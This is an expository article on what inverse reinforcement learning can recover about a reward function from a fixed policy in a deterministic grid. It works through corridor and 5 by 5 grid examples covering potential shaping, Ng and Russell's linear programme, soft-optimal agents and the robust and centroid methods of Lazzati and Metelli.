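# What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from a fixed policy in a deterministic grid

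## Rewards, policies and trajectories in a grid

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Even with unlimited data, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Which rewards these are depends on how the agent chooses its actions, how its surroundings respond, and which stretches of behaviour the observer records. Small grids, in which an agent steps from cell to cell, are a good place to study this because a reader can check the numbers by hand.

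### The corridor and the 5 by 5 grid

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. In a grid, the states are the cells and the actions are the moves. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on the agent's earlier path. In general, the rule may give only probabilities for the next state. If the next state is certain, the dynamics are deterministic.

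The corridor is a small example with three cells in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and two actions, left and right. An agent that tries to move past either end stays where it is. Taking either action in cell 3 gives a reward of 1, and taking either action in any other cell gives 0.

The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state $s$ and action $a$, and the observer assumes the agent accumulates these numbers. In the corridor the number depends only on the cell, so the reward is state-only. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a wider form that assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the wider form adds nothing under fixed dynamics, since one can average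 over the possible next states. A deterministic grid needs no averaging, because each action in a given state leads to only one next state.

A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ Its return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the corridor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always pushes right collects rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, for a return of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Its return is 9 if it starts in cell 2 and 10 if it starts in cell 3.

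The second example is a 5 by 5 grid with four actions (up, down, left and right) and outer walls that work like those of the corridor. The agent starts in one corner, and the opposite corner is an absorbing goal. An agent that reaches the goal stays there whatever it does and, following the convention of Skalse and colleagues for terminal states, collects a reward of 0 from then on. The shortest routes to the goal take 8 moves, four along each side. There are 70 of these routes, and each passes through 9 of the 25 cells, including the start and goal. The grid has no reward of its own yet, so that different agents can pursue different rewards in it.

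### Optimal, soft-optimal and scripted agents

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is fixed if it does not change while the observer collects data, which rules out an agent that is still learning.

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest long-run reward. An action's long-run reward is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that the agent can do afterwards. This sum is usually written $Q(s,a)$, and the highest $Q$ available in a state is the value of that state, $V(s)$. In cell 2 of the corridor, going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going left gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The optimal agent therefore goes right there, as it does in the other two cells.

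Cao and colleagues note that an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Small changes in the reward usually leave the action unchanged, but at some threshold the agent switches to a different one. Many researchers therefore work with a noisier agent.

A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, so the bonus pays the agent for not being too predictable. The weight of the bonus is the temperature $\lambda$. The solution has a simple form:

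$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is again the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, except that the values now include future entropy bonuses. Better actions are likelier, but every action has positive probability. A higher temperature flattens the choice, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero the agent turns back into an optimal one.

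With $\lambda = 1$, the equations for the corridor give values of about 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05 for the three cells. These exceed 8.1, 9 and 10 because of the bonus. The last column below shows the resulting policy, next to the optimal agent's ordinary $Q$ values.

| Cell | Action | Next cell | Reward | $Q$ (optimal agent) | Probability (soft-optimal, $\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 0.33 |
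| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.74 |

The soft-optimal agent errs least often in cell 2, where a wrong move loses the most reward. Because its mistakes depend on the reward, its behaviour reveals more about the reward than an optimal agent's does.

Skalse and colleagues call this the maximal causal entropy policy and write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$. They distinguish it from the Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the same exponential formula to the ordinary $Q$ values and so ignores future bonuses. In the corridor at $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational agent goes right with probabilities 0.69, 0.85 and 0.71. The difference between the two policies is small, but an observer who fits the wrong one will infer a somewhat wrong reward.

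A scripted policy is one that somebody wrote without regard to any reward. "Go right until you hit the wall, then go up" is a script for the 5 by 5 grid. "Always go right" is a script for the corridor, where it happens to produce exactly the same behaviour as the optimal agent, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer does not know the reward function and tries to infer it from the agent's behavior. The observer still knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, as well as the temperature if the agent is soft-optimal.

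A copy of the policy is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but only until conditions change. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent following a copy of the old policy keeps choosing "right", never leaves cell 1 and receives no reward. An observer who knows that the reward is in cell 3 can work out the new best policy and get a return of 8.1 from the same start. Using a reward learned under one set of dynamics to compute a policy under another is called transfer, and it is the main argument for recovering the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes this argument for other agents as well as other surroundings. It says that a reward describes preferences succinctly and stays useful if the second agent's problem differs mildly from the first's, for instance by having extra states.

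Cao and colleagues trace the same idea to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that an econometric model built from people's decision rules will fail when the government changes its policy, because people will then change their rules. Predicting what they will do next requires knowing their goals. Finding a reward that reproduces the old behaviour is not enough, because that reward could still give bad predictions in the rewired corridor.

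Control engineers were the first to pose the inverse problem. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and worked back to the criteria that lead to it, with solutions in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, sought the whole set of performance indices under which a given control law is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, tried the method on mathematical models of human operators for NASA, and warned that without restrictions on the loss function, any control system can be made optimal, even an unstable one. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. In machine learning the problem goes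 back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao and colleagues credit him with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described every reward that makes a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. As a heuristic, they preferred a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

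The meaning of "inverse optimal control" has shifted since then. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the term for learning the map from states to actions, which is nearly the opposite of what Kalman meant.

### Knowing the policy and seeing the trajectories

Knowing what the agent would do in every state is very different from having seen only what it did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents two algorithms that need the entire policy and a third that works from a finite set of trajectories, which is the more realistic case.

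An observer can estimate a policy from trajectories by dividing the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ by the number of times it was in $s$. This ratio converges to $\pi(a\mid s)$, but Cao and colleagues point out that the agent must keep returning to every state for this to work. A soft-optimal agent in the corridor does so without restarts, because it sometimes wanders back to cell 1 from wherever it is. In the 5 by 5 grid the agent gets stuck at the goal, so the observer has to return it to the start repeatedly. After enough restarts, a soft-optimal agent will have tried every action in every cell except the goal.

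If an optimal agent always takes the same 8-move route from the start, a million trajectories reveal no more than one. The observer learns one action in each of 8 cells and nothing about the 16 cells off the route. The starting cell also matters. An optimal agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor passes through all three cells and shows its choice in each, while one that starts in cell 3 stays there and shows only its choice in that cell.

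A visit-count matrix records which cells a set of trajectories covers. It has one row per trajectory and one column per state (or per state-action pair), and the entries are numbers of visits, discounted or not. Take three trajectories of the optimal agent in the corridor, starting in cells 1, 2 and 3, and count each visit at time $t$ as $\gamma^t$:

| Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
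| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The return of a trajectory under a state-only reward is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward of the corresponding cell. With rewards 0, 0 and 1, the three returns are 8.1, 9 and 10, as before. The matrix does not contain the reward, so the observer can fill it in from the recordings and then use it to test any reward. In the 5 by 5 grid, without discounting and with the goal counted once on arrival, a shortest route gives a row of nine ones and sixteen zeros. The agent with the favourite route produces a matrix with a million identical rows.

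### What it means to identify a reward

To describe what a source of data can determine about a reward, Skalse and colleagues treat the source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data an observer would eventually have if that were the agent's reward. For a soft-optimal agent observed in every cell of the corridor, $f$ takes a reward and returns the six probabilities in the last column of the earlier table. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees $f(R^*)$. Any other reward $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$ fits the data exactly as well as $R^*$, so a learning algorithm may choose $R$ even with unlimited data.

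The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the assumed model of the agent predicts the observed behaviour. An optimal agent can choose among several policies when actions tie, so for such an agent the set contains every reward that makes the observed policy one of the optimal ones. Identifiability is relative to a kind of data and an equivalence between rewards, such as differing by an added constant. The reward is identifiable if unlimited data of that kind determine it up to that equivalence.

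Given the dynamics, the policy fixes the distribution of trajectories from any starting cell, so two rewards with the same policy also have the same distribution of trajectories. Observing trajectories from one start instead of the full policy can therefore enlarge the feasible set of rewards but never shrink it.

A large feasible set need not be a problem. Let $g$ be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy in some grid. If any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$, then every feasible reward gives the right answer, and the algorithm can return any of them. Skalse and colleagues call this tolerance of ambiguity. Reproducing an optimal agent's policy in its own corridor requires little information about the reward, but computing a policy for the rewired corridor may require much more.

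The definition of the feasible set assumes that the agent is optimal, and this assumption can be wrong. A scripted agent behaves the same whatever the reward is, so its behaviour is no evidence about any reward. An observer who takes it for an optimal agent will still get a non-empty feasible set, because an all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, and the set will usually contain non-trivial rewards too. The observer cannot tell from the calculation that the agent had no aim.

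### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward without changing behaviour turns up so often that it has a name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were interested in speeding up learning by paying an agent extra rewards along the way, and wanted to know which extras leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential. Then add $\gamma$ times the potential at the next state, minus the potential at the current state:

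$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads.

To see why this is harmless, add up the new rewards along a trajectory of $T$ steps. At time $t$ the agent gains $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ for the state it is about to enter. One step later it loses $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ for leaving that same state. The two cancel, and so do all the others in between, which leaves only the two ends:

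$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

As the trajectory gets longer, $\gamma^T$ goes to zero, and so does the end term. The return therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. From any given start, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the differences in return between policies stay the same. The argument also covers soft-optimal agents, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward.

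If the potential is 10 in cell 3 of the corridor and 0 in the other cells, the new reward is 9 for stepping from cell 2 into cell 3, −9 for stepping back, and 0 for everything else, including staying in cell 3. The agent is now rewarded for entering cell 3 rather than for being there, but always moving right from cell 1 still gives a return of 8.1. From cell 3, staying put now returns 0 instead of 10, and stepping left once before coming back for good returns −0.9 instead of 9.1, so stepping left lowers the return by 0.9 under both rewards. The potential terms cancel because each action leads to the same cell as before, and they may not cancel under new dynamics. The original reward was state-only and the new one is not, so an observer who assumes a state-only reward can rule out some potentials.

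*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that no change other than potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the decision process. Other changes may well be safe in a particular grid. If going left in cell 1 of the corridor carried a penalty of 5, the optimal agent would still go right everywhere. But the ranking of worse policies, which potential shaping preserves, would change because an agent that kept moving left into the wall would score lower.

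If the observer cuts recordings off after a few steps in the 5 by 5 grid, routes that stop in different cells can have different end terms $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, so shaping can change which route has the higher return. The end term can also differ between complete routes to the goal, because they can arrive at different times $T$. Skalse and colleagues require the potential of a terminal state to be 0, which makes the end term 0 for every complete route.

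Because of that requirement, adding a constant to the rewards can change which policy is optimal. In the corridor, adding 1 to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of −10 in every cell, so no preference changes. In the 5 by 5 grid, the goal's reward stays at 0 by convention, so the constant applies only to the moves before it. If each of those moves has a reward of −1, the agent does best to head straight for the goal. Adding 2 raises each of those rewards to 1, and the agent then does best never to reach the goal.

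## An optimal agent that always takes the same route

In the 5 by 5 grid, the agent starts at $(1,1)$ and the goal is at $(5,5)$, where $(x,y)$ is the cell in column $x$ and row $y$. The reward $R$ is $-1$ for each move from any of the 24 cells other than the goal, and 0 once the agent reaches the goal. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An optimal agent then takes one of the 70 shortest routes, for a return of $-(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^7)\approx-5.70$.

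### One route or seventy

All 70 routes have the same return, so an optimal agent can break ties in any way. Suppose a right-first agent goes right whenever that is optimal. In every recording, it follows the bottom row to $(5,1)$ and then the right-hand edge up to the goal, so the observer sees only 9 of the 25 cells.

A mixing agent instead chooses at random, with equal probabilities, among the optimal actions in its current cell. Both right and up are optimal in 16 cells, and only one of them is optimal in the 8 cells along the top and right edges. The mixing agent can take any of the 70 routes and visit any of the 25 cells, but some routes are more likely than others. It takes the right-first agent's route with probability 1/16, because only the first four moves of that route involve a choice. A route that reaches the top or right edge only on its seventh move has probability 1/128. The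 agent visits the corners $(5,1)$ and $(1,5)$ least often, each with probability 1/16 per recording. After 100 recordings, the chance that the observer has missed at least one of these two corners is about 0.3%.

Both agents are optimal for the same reward, but they give the observer different evidence about it. To compare this evidence, we first assume the observer knows the whole policy and ask which rewards make it optimal.

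### Ng and Russell's inequality

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* answers this question for a state-only reward. Let $V(s)$ be the return from state $s$ under the observed policy, $s_\pi$ the state to which the policy leads from $s$, and $s_a$ the state to which some other action $a$ leads. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it:

$$R(s)+\gamma V(s_\pi)\;\ge\;R(s)+\gamma V(s_a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

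The reward $R(s)$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $V(s_\pi)\ge V(s_a)$. The agent must always move to a cell at least as valuable as any other cell within reach. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same steps for uncertain dynamics, comparing average values of the next state instead. In matrix form, the condition becomes $P_\pi V\ge P_a V$, where row $s$ of $P_a$ holds the probabilities of the next state after action $a$, and $P_\pi$ does the same for the policy's own action. In a deterministic grid, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

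The values still depend on the unknown reward. Since $V=R+\gamma P_\pi V$, it follows that $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, and substituting this gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The observer knows everything to the left of $R$, so each row is a linear condition on the rewards. For the corridor, where the agent always goes right, the values are $V(3)=10R(3)$, $V(2)=R(2)+9R(3)$ and $V(1)=R(1)+0.9R(2)+8.1R(3)$. The conditions $V(3)\ge V(2)$ and $V(2)\ge V(1)$ reduce to

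$$R(3)\ge R(2),\qquad R(1)\le 0.1\,R(2)+0.9\,R(3).$$

The third condition, $V(3)\ge V(1)$, follows from these two. The true rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy them, but so do 0.5, −1 and 1, under which the agent crosses a cell with a negative reward to reach one with a positive reward.

The all-zero reward always satisfies the inequality because it makes both sides zero. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. The conditions therefore cannot determine the scale of the reward or rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything.

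### The linear programme

To pick the solution that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, Ng and Russell take, in each state, the gap between the value of the next state under the policy and the value of the next state under the best alternative action. They add up these gaps and subtract a penalty on large rewards:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[V(s_\pi)-V(s_a)\big]-c\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

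subject to the inequality and to a bound $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Without the bound, an observer could double any solution with a positive score and get a better one. The whole problem is a linear programme, since $V$ is linear in $R$ and standard tricks turn the minimum and the absolute values into linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly.

In the corridor the three gaps add up to $3.8R(3)-1.8R(2)-2R(1)$. With $R_{\max}=1$, the solution depends on the penalty coefficient $c$ as follows.

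| Penalty $c$ | $R(1)$ | $R(2)$ | $R(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty between 2 and 3.8 recovers the true reward exactly because it favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the true reward happens to be one of them. If the true rewards were 0.5, −1 and 1, the agent would behave identically and the programme would still return 0, 0 and 1.

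Ng and Russell tried the method on a 5 by 5 grid whose moves, unlike those here, were noisy. The task was to recover the reward from the policy and the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's code repository replicating their paper, describes a start in the lower left, an absorbing goal in the upper right and four compass moves, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction instead. This noise pushes even a deterministic agent off its usual route, so enough recordings would show its choice in every cell outside the goal. In a deterministic grid the right-first agent never leaves its route, so the observer doesn't know its policy in 16 of the cells and cannot write down the inequality for them.

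### What the ties reveal

Ng and Russell's inequality allows for ties, since an agent may have other optimal actions that it never takes. Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. The mixing agent follows such a policy. An observer who knows this can conclude that any action the agent never takes in a given state is strictly worse than the ones it takes there.

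They prove that such a policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. In a deterministic grid with rewards for states and actions, a new reward $R'$ fits the policy exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$R'(s,a)+\gamma\Psi(s')\;\le\;\Psi(s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Psi$ plays the part of the new value function. To construct a feasible reward, pick any $\Psi$, set $R'(s,a)=\Psi(s)-\gamma\Psi(s')$ for each optimal action, and give every other action anything lower. Potential shaping is a special case, but the freedom here is much larger because the penalties for wrong actions can be of any size.

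The reward in the 5 by 5 grid consists of 96 numbers, one for each of four actions in 24 cells. The goal's reward and value stay at 0. The mixing agent's 16 ties give 16 equations, one for each two-by-two block of cells, requiring that going right and then up give the same return as going up and then right. This leaves 80 of the 96 numbers free, apart from the inequalities.

If the observer also knows that the reward is state-only, each equation implies that the two middle cells of its block have the same reward. All cells at the same distance from the start then have the same reward, which leaves 8 unknown numbers instead of 24. All eight must be negative, since otherwise the agent would sometimes do at least as well by pushing against a wall as by moving on. The observer still cannot distinguish a uniform reward of −1 from one in which the two cells next to the goal have a reward of −3.

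Even an observer who knows the right-first agent's policy in every cell can infer only inequalities, not equations, because each untaken action might be worse than the taken one or exactly as good. An observer who wrongly assumes that this agent is maximally supportive will conclude that going up from the start is strictly worse than going right, which rules out the true reward.

None of this matters to an observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same grid. Skalse and colleagues show that exactly the same transformations leave the set of all optimal policies unchanged, so every reward that fits the mixing agent has the correct set of optimal policies.

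### Cells that the agent never enters

Skalse and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the trajectories of a maximally supportive optimal policy. The transformed reward must keep the same optimal actions in the cells the agent visits, but it may make any actions optimal in the other cells. This makes no difference for the mixing agent, because it visits every cell. But if the 16 cells outside the bottom row and right-hand edge have a reward of −2 instead of −1, the right-first agent's route becomes the only optimal one, so even an agent that mixes over all optimal actions stays on it.

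The agent could walk into the 16 cells, and this limits what their rewards can be. Suppose the observer's candidate reward is 10 for every action taken in them. An agent that entered and stayed there would get a value of 100, so the agent's route would not be optimal under this candidate. The observer can fix this by assigning a reward of −96 to every action that leads off the route. Leaving is then worth at most $-96+0.9\times100=-6$, which is less than the −5.70 from following the route from the start. The later cells on the route have higher values, so the same penalty is enough there too.

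This candidate fits every recording perfectly but fails if the agent starts in the middle of the grid. Under the true reward, the agent would go to the goal from there, but under the candidate it would wander around the middle forever. Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues covers such cases. The unvisited cells can have almost any rewards, as long as the penalty for entering them is large enough to offset those rewards. A soft-optimal agent would eventually enter all these cells, so its recordings leave rewards this unconstrained only in places it can't reach.

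### Random mistakes and scripts

Noise makes an agent visit more cells, but it doesn't necessarily reveal more about the reward in each cell. An epsilon-greedy agent takes an optimal action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the four actions at random. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and right-first tie-breaking, its preferred action has probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. These probabilities are the same whether a mistake lowers the return by 0.01 or 1,000.

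Skalse and colleagues prove that an object computed from another leaves at least as much about the reward undetermined as the original does. An observer can compute the epsilon-greedy policy from the optimal policy by mixing in the random actions, and can recover the optimal policy by keeping the most likely action in each cell, or all of the most likely ones if the agent mixes over ties. The two policies therefore reveal the same amount about the reward. The recordings still differ, because epsilon-greedy's random actions eventually take the right-first agent into the 16 missing cells, where the observer learns which action the agent prefers but not by how much.

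The script "go right until you hit the wall, then go up" produces exactly the same recordings as the right-first agent, but because the script ignores the reward, its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Anything an observer infers about the reward from these recordings therefore depends on the belief that the agent was optimal.

### Acting without knowing the reward

An observer can sometimes act well even when the feasible rewards disagree about what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which went on to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, keep the whole feasible set and ask how much harm the ambiguity can do. They describe the observer's task by a set of options and a loss $L(r,x)$, which is what the observer loses by choosing option $x$ if the true reward is $r$. Most algorithms pick some feasible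 reward and act as if it were true, which gives no bound on the actual loss. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\;L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the feasible set. They call the resulting number the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is small, the observer can go ahead. If it is large, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee. When the option is itself a reward, the best choice may even lie outside the feasible set.

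For example, suppose the observer wants to know how much better it is, from cell 1 of the corridor, always to go right than always to go left. The answer is $-9R(1)+0.9R(2)+8.1R(3)$. If the rewards are state-only and lie between 0 and 1, the feasible answers run from 0 (for the all-zero reward) to 9 (for rewards of 0, 1 and 1). The robust answer is the midpoint, 4.5, which is off by at most 4.5. An observer who picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by 9. The true answer is 8.1, so the robust answer is off by 3.6 here.

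Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves problems of this form, in which the observer estimates the difference in return between two policies. It finds the largest and smallest differences over the feasible set, then returns their midpoint as the estimate and half the gap between them as the worst-case error. The data can include demonstrations by agents within some distance $t$ of optimal, and comparisons between trajectories or between policies. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's loss exceeds the smallest possible worst-case loss by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. The number of recordings needed grows polynomially, though with the fifth power of episode length.

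The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint strictly. No such reward exists if the observer takes the agent to be exactly optimal, since no policy can be better than optimal. The observer must therefore allow the right-first agent some slack, with $t$ above zero. The all-zero reward then meets the assumption if there are no comparisons to satisfy.

In the paper's experiment, an imaginary person, Alice, has preferences over a ball, a square and a triangle that lie along a three-lane road. Her true rewards for them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and her preference for always steering right over always steering left has a strength of 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, Rob-ReL computed a feasible range of −0.62 to 1.02 for that strength. It returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, compared with about 1.64 for an arbitrary feasible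 reward. The actual error was only 0.19, but because the range includes both negative and positive values, the data did not determine even which policy Alice preferred.

In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suggest that guarding against the worst case may be too conservative. The worst-case solution is also hard to compute when the task is to choose a policy for a new environment. They instead minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set, which is much easier because a policy's return is linear in the reward. A policy's average return over many rewards therefore equals its return under the average reward, the centroid, so the observer only has to plan with that one reward.

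The answer depends on which bounded part the observer averages over. An obvious choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this can favour some policies over others before any data come in. They bound the optimal values and the cost of a single wrong action instead, with limits chosen so that every deterministic policy has an equally large set of rewards. For a deterministic optimal agent, the centroid then has a very simple form, up to scale and an added constant:

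- 1 for the action the agent took in each state it visited
- 0 for every other action in those states
- $1/A$ for every action in an unvisited state, where $A$ is the number of actions

In the 5 by 5 grid, the last number is 1/4. The observer needs few recordings to get all this right. If the agent visits $n$ states, and one recording includes the least visited of them with probability $p$, then $\log(n/\delta)/p$ recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability $1-\delta$, provided that each recording has at least as many steps as the grid has states. For the right-first agent, $n=9$ and $p=1$, so the bound is six recordings at $\delta=0.05$, although one would be enough in a deterministic grid.

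Lazzati and Metelli also prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment, from the original start, gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward. In the 5 by 5 grid, this result requires the planner to treat the goal as an ordinary cell, where the agent collects 1 for repeating its recorded action. If the observer resets the goal's reward to 0, moving to the goal from $(5,4)$ gives a return of 1, while stepping back and forth along the route gives about 4.74, so the agent never reaches the goal.

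The guarantee does not hold from other starting cells. An agent in the middle cell $(3,3)$ can reach the recorded route in two moves by going down or right, and both options have a value of 8.575 under the centroid. Going right leads to the goal in 4 moves, but going down takes 8. Going up to the top row and then right also takes 4 moves, yet its value is about 7.42, lower than that of the 8-move route. The centroid gives the agent reward for rejoining the recorded route but not for reaching the goal sooner.

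The paper's simulations show the same tendency under new dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli used deterministic 10 by 10 grids with four moves and an action for staying put, then reversed the effect of every move. The recorded agent moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the reversed grid, the policy from the centroid closely resembled one designed to match the agent's original visits to states and actions as nearly as possible. Both tended to repeat the recorded actions in the recorded cells. This shows how the method behaves, but it is not evidence that the policy does well under the agent's true reward.

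Recordings that start in cell 1 of the original corridor cover all three cells, so the centroid is 1 for "right" everywhere and 0 for "left". In the rewired corridor, where "right" moves the agent left, planning with this centroid reproduces the old policy and leaves the agent in cell 1 with no true reward. Planning with the centroid also reproduces the old policy in any other environment with the same states and actions, if the recordings cover every state and no extra constraint forbids the old actions, because copying then earns the centroid's maximum of 1 at every step.

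Lazzati and Metelli intend the method for an observer who knows only the demonstrations and how the agent chooses its actions. They note that their balance between policies may fail in the new environment, and that the method so far handles only problems small enough to list every state. An observer of the corridor who knows that the reward depends only on the state can do better without averaging, because the rewiring only swaps the names of the two moves. Heading for cell 3 therefore remains optimal under every such reward that fits the original behaviour.

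## A noisy agent observed in every cell

An optimal agent shows which action it prefers in each cell but not by how much, so an observer can only write down inequalities. A soft-optimal agent also makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more value. Suppose an observer has watched such an agent long enough to know the probability of every action in every cell, and also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Many rewards still fit, but the observer can specify any one of them by choosing one number for each cell.

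### Why the mistakes are informative

The formula for the soft-optimal policy comes from a maximisation in a single state. The agent chooses a probability $m(a)$ for each action. If $Q(s,a)$ already includes everything that follows the action, the agent wants the largest possible value of

$$\sum_a m(a)\big[Q(s,a)-\lambda\log m(a)\big],$$

where the logarithms are the entropy bonus. Solving the soft-optimal formula for $Q$ gives $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and substituting this turns the sum into

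$$V(s)-\lambda\sum_a m(a)\log\frac{m(a)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if $m=\pi$. The agent therefore does best by choosing $\pi$, which gives it $V(s)$.

For any two actions $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

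In cell 2 of the corridor, with $\lambda=1$, the agent goes right with probability 0.851 and left with probability 0.149, so going right must be worth $\log(0.851/0.149)\approx1.74$ more than going left. An epsilon-greedy agent's mistakes would not reveal the size of this difference, because their frequency does not depend on it.

A soft-optimal agent's behavior can distinguish rewards that produce the same optimal policy. For example, state-only rewards of (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, −1, 1) in cells 1, 2 and 3 both make an optimal agent go right in every cell. A soft-optimal agent goes right in these cells with probabilities 0.67, 0.85 and 0.74 under the first reward, and 0.40, 0.79 and 0.85 under the second. Under the second, it usually goes left in cell 1 because staying there gives a reward of 0.5, while reaching cell 3 requires passing through cell 2, where the reward is −1.

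Skalse and colleagues point out a similar effect when a person compares pairs of trajectories. If errors are more likely when the two returns are close, an observer can infer the size of the difference from the error rates. Error-free comparisons show only which return is higher, so the noisy data are less ambiguous. The effect depends on the exact form of the noise, and many other forms would not produce it.

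### One free number per cell

Taking logarithms of the policy and writing out $Q$ gives, in a deterministic grid,

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s').$$

If the observer knew the values, they could calculate the reward directly from this. But the values depend on the unknown reward, and the policy shows only how the values of actions differ within a cell.

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues establishes that the policy puts no restriction on the values at all. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function has $v$ as its soft value function and the given policy as its soft-optimal policy:

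$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s').$$

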